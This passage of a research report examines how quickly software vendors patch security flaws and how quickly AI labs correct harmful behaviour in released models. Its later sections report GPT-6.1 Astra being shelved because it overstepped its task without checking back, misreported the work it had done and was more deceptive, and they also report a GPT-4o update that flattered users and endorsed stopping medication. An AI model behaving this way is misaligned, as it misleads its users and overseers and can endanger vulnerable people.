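Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, estimated that timely disclosure shortened patching of web browsers by around 50 days, half the study's average of 100 days. But Jo counted a flaw as disclosed on time if its details were published within the period set by the research programme that reported it, and at least one of those programmes, Google's Project Zero, publishes once the vendor has released a patch. An early patch can therefore cause timely disclosure, and some of the 50 days must come from that.

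Other outside pressure seems to speed up patching too. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, also modelled how long flaws survived and found that vendors patched faster when they faced pressure from legislation. Vendors patched flaws that exposed or corrupted data sooner than flaws that only knocked a system offline. The study also found that open-source vendors, whose code anyone may read and reuse, behaved differently from proprietary ones. In Arora and colleagues' data, open-source vendors patched faster. Many open-source projects have few or no employees, so comparing vendors by size without accounting for their type could make an effect of open development look like an effect of small size.

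Investors also react to published flaws. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that when a flaw was announced, the vendor's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average, and by more if no patch was available. Small vendors lost more than large ones, which should give a small listed company more reason to patch quickly, since one flaw may affect its only product. If small vendors do have stronger incentives and still patch no faster, one possible reason is a shortage of staff, although nobody has tested this.

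### Market position in web browsers

A vendor can have a small staff and a huge number of users, and its market position may affect how quickly it patches flaws separately from its headcount. Jo studied this using 586 pairs of flaws and browsers from 2007 to 2016. Jo chose not to use company size because the vendors ranged from a non-profit foundation to some of the largest companies in the world, and Jo thought size would not capture the differences between them.

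Jo started from a mathematical model. Browsers are free, so in the model n vendors compete on security alone, and each earns an amount a per user. A share B of users are loyal and never switch. The rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. If φ stands for the cost of improving security, each vendor does best by choosing the security level

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

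A monopolist would choose a security level of zero, since its users can't switch to a rival. With two or more vendors, the level falls as the number of vendors grows. Going from two vendors to four lowers it by 13 percent, because each vendor wins a smaller share of the users who switch. Security is also 29 percent lower if half of all users are loyal and never switch than if everybody might. The model therefore predicts that, as long as a vendor has some competition, it will work harder on security with fewer rivals, unless it has so many loyal users that few others are left to win.

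The patch times roughly agreed. Vendors released patches about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. Vendors with more than 40 or 50 percent of the market were slower, but this was statistically significant in only one of Jo's two types of regression. Only 9 percent of the observations involved a browser with over half the market. Because Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the flaws, the results may also depend a good deal on what was happening inside Microsoft in those years, even though Jo controlled for a steady trend over time.

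Jo's estimates for individual vendors are better evidence about the effect of headcount. After controlling for the severity and type of flaw, the age of the software and other factors, Jo found that Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, both patched about 23 to 31 days faster than Microsoft. Google had tens of thousands of employees for most of this period, while Mozilla had roughly a thousand at most. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why Microsoft was slower, since Google was also large.

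### Google's figures, and the wait after the repair

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in Google's software and other companies'. It gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch, with 14 more if the patch is nearly ready, and then publishes the flaw. Ryan Schoen of Project Zero compiled the results for flaws the team reported from 2019 to 2021.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix | Fixed within 90 days |
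|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |

These results don't clearly show that larger companies patch more slowly. Linux, a free operating system maintained by volunteers and employees of many firms, was more than three times as fast as Microsoft. But Google and Mozilla were again almost level, and Adobe, with a fraction of Apple's workforce, was only four days faster than Apple. Schoen grouped the remaining vendors together, with an average of 44 days. That group can't represent small companies because it includes Facebook, Intel and Amazon's cloud business alongside small open-source projects.

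Google compiled these numbers and performs well in them, although Schoen says that Project Zero treats Google's Chrome browser exactly as an outside researcher would. Many of the samples are very small. Google's average fell from 49 days in 2019 to 22 in 2020 and rose to 53 in 2021, which reflects the flaws the team happened to find more than any change in Google's size. The averages also leave out the 25 of 376 reports that vendors refused to fix or had not yet fixed. Every vendor in the table was working under a threat of publication, so the figures only show how vendors perform under that pressure.

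For open-source browsers, Schoen could measure separately how long a vendor took to write a fix and how long it then took to release it. WebKit is the browser engine in Apple's Safari.

| Browser | Flaws | Days from report to repaired code | Days from repaired code to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

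For Google's Chrome and Apple's WebKit, more than four-fifths of the total time to fix a flaw came after engineers had written and published the fix. Apple took about six days longer than Google to write a fix, but over five weeks longer to deliver it to users. Firefox's division of time between these stages is not comparable, because Mozilla holds back its fixed code so that attackers can't study it before users have the update. These figures suggest that if size slows a vendor down, it does so mainly in testing and release, and much less in programming.

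Google's phones make a useful check on all this. Its Pixel phones received patches after 72 days on average, the same as Samsung's Android phones and almost the same as Apple's iPhones, at 70. The same company thus took less than half as long with Chrome as with its phones. Google's headcount was identical in both cases, so the difference must lie in the products and how Google releases them. (Only six of the flaws were in Pixel phones.)

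A similar spread appears when different vendors patch the same flaw. For flaws that affected several vendors' products, Lin, Hassan and Adams (2024) found median gaps between the first and last patch of 35 days to more than a year. During that gap, the slowest vendor's customers are exposed to a flaw that its competitors have already made public. The gap is far larger than Arora and colleagues' size ratio would produce, which again suggests that vendors' patching speeds differ a lot for reasons other than headcount.

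### Patches that don't work

A fast patch helps less if it leaves the flaw in place. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected more than 4,000 repairs to 682 open-source projects and looked for flaws that took more than one attempt to fix. They excluded repairs that developers had split into pieces on the same day, which left 440 flaws, and checked 50 of these by hand. In 26 cases the first patch had not fully fixed the flaw, and in 17 it had caused a new fault. Extrapolated to the whole collection, these counts imply that about 7 percent of security patches were incomplete and about 5 percent broke something else. The true rates are probably higher, since Li and Paxson could find a second attempt only if its description mentioned the first.

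The 5 percent is well below Brooks's estimate of 20 to 50 percent. One reason may be that security patches are small. The median security patch in Li and Paxson's collection changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other repairs, and 70 percent of the security patches touched a single file.

When a patch was incomplete, though, developers typically took half a year to finish it. Averaged over all patches, this adds about 13 days to the life of a flaw (7 percent of 182 days). If a vendor saved ten days by skipping tests, but this doubled its share of incomplete patches, its users would be worse off even though it would appear faster in every table above. Extra checking at a large company may therefore be worth some delay. Li and Paxson did not compare projects by the number of people working on them, so it is unknown whether large vendors write better patches.

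They also estimated how long flaws had been in the code before anyone repaired them. In the typical project the median was at least 438 days, and a third of all the flaws were more than three years old. The 40-day difference between Google and Microsoft looks small by comparison. A vendor with enough security staff to find its flaws a few months earlier would help its users more than one that released its patches a week sooner.

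### Vendors and their customers

Most recent statistics on patching and company size describe organizations that install patches written by others. Their delays start when the vendor releases a patch. In *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein followed more than 150,000 medium and large American organizations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57 percent used web server software with severe known flaws, even though secure versions were available for free.

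Size does not seem to help customers much either. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* compared small, medium and large organizations by number of employees and found little difference in how fast they closed flaws. Large organizations had more people for the work but also more software to patch. A chart in NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management*, a summary of the study by Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, shows that the rate of vulnerable software was about 5 percentage points higher among organizations with busy websites. The rate was about 11 points lower among those that rented their servers from a cloud company, presumably because the cloud company made updating easier.

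Healthcare organizations took 87 days on average to close critical flaws at small sites, 30 at medium ones and 20 at large ones, according to figures from the security firm Black Duck reported by Woollacott in *Vulnerability management complexity is leaving enterprises at serious risk*. But a large company can run a small site, so these figures don't quite compare large companies with small ones.

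The newest data don't allow a good comparison either. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) and Northwoods Security Notes' *Your Patch Window Is Now Your Attack Window*. Small and midsize businesses installed Microsoft's patches in a median of 7.7 days in late 2025, according to data from the security company Acronis reported in SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks* (2026). These figures don't show that small companies patch faster, because Acronis counted routine updates from one vendor, many of which install automatically, and had no large companies to compare.

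Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) is closer to the vendor's situation, because it covers flaws that organizations found in 1.6 million of their own applications. Half of the flaws were still open after 243 days, and the median organization fixed about a tenth of its backlog each month. The report does not break these figures down by organization size. The main evidence on how headcount relates to vendors' patching speed is therefore still Arora and colleagues' data from the early 2000s, which predate the industry's move from occasional downloads to frequent automatic updates.

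### From software flaws to AI models

The evidence on patching applies most directly to the ordinary software around an AI model. If an AI office assistant leaks data because its scaffolding passes text from a stranger's email to the model without any checks, that is a conventional security flaw, and engineers can write, test and ship a conventional patch.

When a lab runs its model on its own computers, it mostly avoids the weeks or months that customers take to install a software patch. It might also avoid some of the wait between repair and release, which took up most of Apple's 73 days and is a stage where large vendors seem to lose time. Models with published weights are an exception.

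Faults that a model has learned in training are hard to compare with software flaws, because developers can't fix them by changing seven lines of code. The hazard ratio depends on a flaw being either open or closed, as software flaws usually are. Retraining might instead cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60 percent to 5 (these figures are invented) without reaching zero. Researchers would have to decide what counts as patched before they could time anything, and under a strict definition they could record a fast lab as never having finished. Incomplete patches would probably also be more common than 7 percent.

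Publicity probably puts pressure on AI labs too, since they have reputations and customers to lose. But publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing most software flaws, because anyone can copy and paste a jailbreak, whereas turning the description of a flaw into a working attack often takes skill. If that makes researchers more reluctant to publish, labs will feel less of the pressure that most influenced software vendors.

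Too few safety fixes at frontier labs are also publicly documented to detect an effect as small as the one Arora and colleagues estimated. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent difference in patch rates at a 5 percent significance level, a study split evenly between large and small labs would need records of roughly 4,000 completed fixes, by a standard formula for this kind of model. Public accounts number in the dozens at best. They might reveal only a much larger difference, with big labs taking perhaps two or three times as long as small ones.

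## Do release procedures and older products slow fixes down?

Headcount explains little of the difference between vendors' patching speeds, and in the browsers that Project Zero tracked, much of the wait came after engineers had fixed the code. An established product can lengthen that wait because the vendor has to avoid breaking the work of people who depend on it, and may have promised them how long a version will last or when updates will arrive. In this report, a legacy commitment is a promise or dependence that keeps an older product running and limits how its maker may change it. Large companies tend to have more of these commitments, but a small company with one old, popular program can also have many.

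### Why a finished repair waits

Compatibility testing takes up some of the time. A vendor that supports four versions of a program, each on three operating systems and in five common configurations, has 60 combinations to test. A fix that works in 59 of them may still stop some customers from opening their files.

Many vendors also release patches on fixed dates. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of each month, so that customers can plan testing and installation. If engineers finish patches at random times, the average patch waits about 15 days for the next release, and one that just misses a release waits four or five weeks.

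A vendor can release an urgent fix outside its regular schedule. In July 2025, Microsoft's monthly release only partly fixed a flaw in SharePoint, a program that businesses and governments use to manage documents, and attackers exploited what remained. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Microsoft issued an emergency update on Sunday 20 July, 12 days after the first patch, instead of waiting for the next monthly release on 12 August. By then, hackers had reportedly used the flaw to break into American government agencies, universities and energy companies.

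Old code is slower to repair because the people who wrote it have often left and other programs may depend on its quirks. Repairs also compete with new features for engineers' time, and customers will pay for new features but expect security patches for free.

### Microsoft's backlog in 2026

Microsoft faced all of these pressures in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was very good at finding security flaws. The organizations were meant to repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. ProPublica viewed a recording of a Microsoft meeting about the project in mid-May, along with internal documents. A manager told the engineers that Mythos was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them.

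In April, Mythos found 90 flaws in SharePoint that Microsoft classed as critical and 141 that it classed as important, and it found more in the first half of May. Critical flaws include those that let a malicious program spread between computers by itself, while important ones can expose or corrupt users' data. Hans Andersen, an engineering manager, pleaded with the teams to reduce their April backlogs. They had about two weeks left, because Microsoft was treating 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up. One engineer found it reassuring that attackers did not have Microsoft's source code, but colleagues replied that parts of it had leaked over the years.

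The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first and start on the important ones in August. An important flaw found in April would therefore wait at least three months before the team began work on it, longer than the 83 days Microsoft took on average to fix flaws Project Zero reported. After the important flaws, the team would start on roughly 300 moderate ones. The documents did not mention low-severity flaws.

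Mythos had also found hundreds of critical or important flaws in products besides SharePoint, including the Microsoft 365 office programs, the Teams conferencing service and the Copilot AI assistant. Most were still unpatched in mid-May, but many may have been found only a few weeks earlier. The plan to leave important SharePoint flaws until August is better evidence of a serious delay.

Microsoft then released more than 200 patches in June, which industry experts called a record, and more than 600 on 14 July. Dustin Childs, who runs a programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws, counted only seven flaws of low or moderate severity in the July batch. Attackers were already exploiting one of those seven.

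Microsoft told ProPublica that security was its top priority and that the comments at the meeting reflected its sense of urgency. It played down the 31 May deadline, saying attackers had been getting faster at exploiting new flaws for some time. It also said it had invested heavily in staff and in AI tools for triage, but it would not say how many flaws it had patched since the meeting.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, criticized the order in which Microsoft fixes flaws because an attacker can combine several minor ones into a serious attack, as Mythos can. Microsoft replied that it had long taken such combinations into account, though it was reconsidering how it rates low and moderate flaws.

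### Was the backlog due to size?

The most obvious cause is the number of flaws found, which affected many organizations besides Microsoft. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and several open-source projects. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490, and the total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Microsoft's 14 July patches would make up only about a quarter of the July total, even if all of them were counted in it. Epoch AI notes that some of the rise may reflect more people looking for flaws, as well as better tools for finding them. Apple limited submissions to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, because it could not keep up (MacRumors, 2026).

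A surge like this would overwhelm a team of almost any size. If a team is busy 80 percent of the time and reports triple, each month brings 2.4 months of work, so the backlog grows by 1.4 months of work every month until the company adds staff, speeds up repairs or ignores some reports. Anthropic had given only about 50 full-time Microsoft employees access to Mythos, and they found enough flaws to keep the SharePoint team busy for months. Finding flaws now took much less effort, but engineers still had to write and test patches to fix them.

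Staffing was the factor most clearly under Microsoft's control. ProPublica reports that the company's security response centre had been understaffed for years, even before AI tools added to its workload. Former employees said that Microsoft saw patching as a cost and new products as a source of profit, and was reluctant to put its best engineers on security. Microsoft does not discuss internal staffing decisions but said it had invested in keeping customers secure.

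ProPublica had earlier investigated a case in which business interests may have mattered even more. An engineer, Harris, said he had pleaded with Microsoft for several years to address a flaw that threatened its government customers. He recalled a product leader saying that acknowledging the flaw could cost the company a multibillion-dollar deal. Microsoft said its assessment had gone through several reviews and agreed with the industry consensus. If Harris's account is right, the managers who heard his warning had a financial reason not to act on it, and the delay had little to do with how many people had to be consulted.

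Old code probably made the backlog worse, since ProPublica says many Microsoft products contain decades-old code. But it doesn't say how many of the new flaws were in old code, and outsiders can't tell how much longer those took to fix. Age is also hard to separate from size, because a company usually needs decades to build up that much old software, and most companies that last that long with popular products become large.

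Microsoft's size contributed to the backlog in at least one way, because more products mean more places for flaws, and popular products attract more attackers. Size may also have helped Microsoft respond, since few small vendors could test and release 600 patches in one day. Microsoft tripled its output within a month, although the true increase in capacity could be smaller because some of July's patches may have been nearly ready in June. The surge in discoveries probably explains why the backlog appeared so suddenly, and thin staffing is the most likely reason Microsoft was poorly prepared to handle it. Very little in ProPublica's account suggests that the company's total number of employees caused the problem.

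### Fixed model versions

AI labs have much less old code than Microsoft, but they have made similar commitments to customers. Many businesses build products that send requests to a lab's model through an application programming interface (API). For example, a company might use a model to pull the totals out of invoices and spend weeks adjusting its instructions until the results are reliable, so it does not want the model's behaviour to change suddenly.

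Labs offer model versions that don't change, often with a date in the name, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. Retraining a model to remove a fault produces a new version, so the fix reaches only the customers who switch to it. Everyone else keeps the fault until the lab retires the old version. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe some older models as "legacy", which means customers can still use them but the lab no longer updates them. A lab can still put a new filter around an old model, because it runs the model on computers it controls or rents, but this mitigates the fault without removing it from the model.

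Labs normally have to give notice before retiring a product. The notice periods below come from the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the December version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Type of model | Ordinary notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | at least 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialized variants | at least 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | can be as short as 2 weeks |
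| Anthropic, publicly released | at least 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster if safety or compliance requires it. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its cloud service, ordinarily sets a model's retirement date 18 months after launch, but it can also retire one in an emergency over security problems. Anthropic lists no such exception, although it would presumably not keep a dangerous model running for the full 60-day notice period. Notice periods therefore probably delay fixes mainly for faults that the lab judges tolerable during triage.

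Several versions also run at the same time. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two more marked for retirement but still running. If all 18 shared a fault, Anthropic would have to retrain or filter each one, or persuade customers to switch models. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their platforms, so customers there may lose an old version earlier or later than customers who use Anthropic's own platform.

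There is little sign that these commitments become more burdensome as a lab grows. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the model retirements it announced in January and June 2025. For every retirement date it has announced since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days' notice, even though its staff has grown several times over. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so a shortage of computing power may be limiting how long faults in old models last.

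Fixed versions can also speed up a response, because they keep an older model ready for a rollback.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

Customers can strongly resist the retirement of an older model, as they did when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. When the company introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once. Users complained that this disrupted their work, and OpenAI restored some of the models, according to VentureBeat.

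OpenAI (2026) gave its own explanation in January, when it announced a second attempt to retire GPT-4o. Some paying users had said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI had since given its newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm they were. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given ChatGPT's audience, that is hundreds of thousands of people.

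OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after the announcement. Business and education customers could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks (OpenAI). Outside programmers had access for longer. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 version to shut down on 23 October, and a customer on OpenAI's forum complained that another shutdown, on 14 January 2027, was coming "without required notice". On that schedule, some form of GPT-4o would remain available for 11 months after its removal from ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

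OpenAI's account of restoring GPT-4o does not show that the company knowingly left a fault in place to please its customers. OpenAI says it brought the model back because users wanted it, but it does not mention a specific fault that it knew about and could have removed. The best-known fault came from a spring 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI had rolled that update back months before the dispute. The warmth that users missed may be related to flattery, since both make a conversation more pleasant, but that is a guess about the model and does not show what OpenAI knew.

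There is firmer evidence that labs keep offering models they know are weaker in some respects than their newer ones. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the new model as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, a month before Astra's release, OpenAI was directing customers to GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for models that would shut down as late as December. It evidently expected many of them to use the weaker model for some time. But a model can be less robust than its successor and still be acceptably safe, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep GPT-5.6 Sol, such as cost. First-hand sources do not establish that either OpenAI or Anthropic left a specific, known fault unfixed because customers depended on the affected model.

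### Staged rollout and launch approval

In a staged rollout, a lab releases a new model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

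The first stage has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of it appearing at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

That is about 26 percent for 3,000 conversations and 95 percent for 30,000. Somebody also has to recognize the fault when it appears, which is hard if each answer looks harmless and the damage builds up over weeks.

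Staged release delays corrections too if the lab applies it to every release. Suppose a lab gives a corrected model to 1 percent of users for two days, then to 10 percent for another two days, before releasing it to everyone. Because 99 percent of users still have the fault in the first stage and 90 percent in the second, the average user is exposed to it for 3.78 days longer (0.99 × 2 + 0.90 × 2) than if everyone had received the correction at once. The wait is worth it only if the correction has a real chance of causing new problems. That is more likely with a retrained model than with a rollback to a version that people have already used for months, so it makes sense for a lab to let rollbacks skip the stages.

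Before releasing a model, the lab tests it against set standards, and someone has the power to refuse launch approval. For Astra, OpenAI added a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Even OpenAI's own staff could not use Astra until it had passed. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Such requirements can also delay training. OpenAI paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller runs.

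Each check gives the lab another chance to catch a fault before it reaches users, although checks can fail, as when OpenAI's review approved the flattering GPT-4o update. A model retrained to correct an old fault may have to go through the same checks as a new product. These checks add to the recorded repair time, while faults caught before launch are not included in repair statistics. A lab with strict approval could therefore look slow in a comparison of repair times even if its users encountered fewer faults.

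### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's approval process stopped a major release in September 2026. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal first reported this, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with the launch.

The model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. But it fell short on staying within the limits of its task and on telling users accurately what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the Journal's report that it was also more deceptive than the previous version. It would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite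 Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The reduced laziness and the overreach may have been connected. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour.

Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Stanciuc reports that OpenAI would work on making later models safer instead of shipping this one. Either way, the public never encountered these faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had thousands of employees by then and a product with an enormous audience, so a company of that size can evidently still stop a launch a few weeks beforehand. Stopping it was probably easier than withdrawing the model after release would have been, because no customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor was less than a month old.

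Nothing OpenAI disclosed suggests that shelving the model delayed a safety fix. Such a delay could happen in another case, because labs often combine many changes in one version. If a version contained both an urgent fix and a new fault, the lab would have to release both or spend time separating them.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The American government had already taken on some of that role in June, when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). An outside approver might stop a launch that a lab's managers would allow for commercial reasons. But it could also delay a corrected model, because the lab would have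 one more party to consult, unless the rules let urgent fixes go out first and be reviewed afterwards.

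## How quickly have labs corrected harmful behaviour in released models?

OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra without inconveniencing customers because no customers were using it. When a lab discovers a fault after release, people are already encountering it. This has happened publicly to several labs since 2024. Their statements and press reports give dates for some or all of five events: the release, the first warning, the first mitigation, the fix and the explanation. The best-documented case is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

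### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users reported that it had praised a plainly ridiculous business idea and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

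Complaints started right away. OpenAI's staff monitored usage and read feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they started a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The company published a short explanation that week and a detailed one on Friday 2 May.

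OpenAI mitigated the fault about two days after the first complaints and completed the rollback after about four. It then had roughly 3,000 employees and about 500 million weekly users. A smaller staff would hardly have been faster, because the rollback required little new engineering and OpenAI spent about half of the four days working out whether the complaints reflected a real fault. A smaller company would have had to do that too, probably with fewer complaints to go on.

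### The overruled testers

OpenAI had a warning before the launch, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and tried the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going.

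OpenAI gives a milder account. It says that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI has acknowledged. In both accounts, the company knew that testers had doubts and launched anyway because the user trials looked good.

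The warning reached the people making the decision, who gave it too little weight, whereas structural secrecy would predict that it got lost between departments. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, when it was far smaller than OpenAI was in 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when nobody can measure it precisely.

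Size may have contributed indirectly. HH combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A lab with more teams can put more changes into each update, and six changes make 15 pairs that might interact badly. But OpenAI tested the combined model, so a test for sycophancy might have caught the fault regardless of how many teams had contributed.

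### What the rollback left in place

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery in four days but left a milder form in place.

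The company's first warning about the milder form had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked senior colleagues to investigate. Although the warning had reached the chief executive without passing through layers of management, OpenAI still didn't see how common such conversations were. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not begun searching conversations for signs of distress.

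In August, about five months after the emails and more than three months after the rollback, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Those cases do not show how much of the harm sycophancy caused, or how much a faster fix would have prevented.

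The repairs are also hard to check. According to a Georgetown Law brief from July 2025, OpenAI had neither published technical details of its corrections nor arranged outside verification. Nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of very advanced AI had reportedly left in the months after May 2024, according to the same brief. The company was hiring quickly over roughly the same period. Those researchers may not have worked on ChatGPT's tone, but a lab can evidently grow while its safety staff shrinks.

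### Grok

xAI had a workforce in the low thousands in 2025, including the staff of the social network X, with which it had merged in March. Its chatbot had three widely reported failures between May 2025 and January 2026.

The "white genocide" posts began after somebody changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. They stopped within a day, and xAI explained the following evening that the change had bypassed its review process. In February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI quickly reversed that change too. In both cases, one person could change what Grok told millions of people without anyone else's approval. Requiring few approvals makes a prompt quick to repair but also easy to break, and comparing repair times would measure only how quickly xAI made the repairs.

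After the May incident, xAI said it would add checks on prompt changes and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, it updated code that supplied instructions to Grok's account on X, and the bot began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. It disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. On 12 July, xAI apologized and said the update had reactivated outdated instructions, which the company had since removed. Within days, users found that Grok 4, a newly released model, would give its surname as Hitler, apparently because it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier posts. xAI announced a correction on 15 July.

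The third failure lasted much longer. In late December 2025, users on X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or even less. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers, which reduced the number of images but let subscribers keep making them. By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. X then said it was stopping all users from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after that announcement, it still produced sexualized images of people, even when told that those people had not consented.

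xAI therefore took less than a day to stop one kind of harm and about three weeks to restrict another, without fully succeeding. Its headcount can't explain the difference. The May and July faults came from instructions that xAI could delete, and nobody at the company had an obvious reason to keep them. Image editing was a popular feature, so xAI had to decide how much of it to give up, and then tell permitted edits from forbidden ones.

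### Meta and Google

Meta employed about 76,000 people in mid-2025. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta had already put some restrictions in place after the newspaper shared its findings. On 14 August, Reuters published extracts from internal guidelines that had allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

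Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. In January 2026, about nine months after the Journal's article, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version.

According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. Having more people sign off did not stop a bad rule in this case. Deleting the passages would have taken minutes, so limited engineering capacity can't explain why they remained until August. Either nobody with authority reviewed them again after April, or somebody did and left them in place. Meta has not published enough to show which.

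Google's response to problems with its Gemini image generator in 2024 shows that a very large company can act quickly. Google added the feature on 1 February. About three weeks later, users drew attention to pictures that showed, for example, Black and Asian people as German soldiers in the Second World War. Google acknowledged the problem on 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next day. On 23 February, it explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

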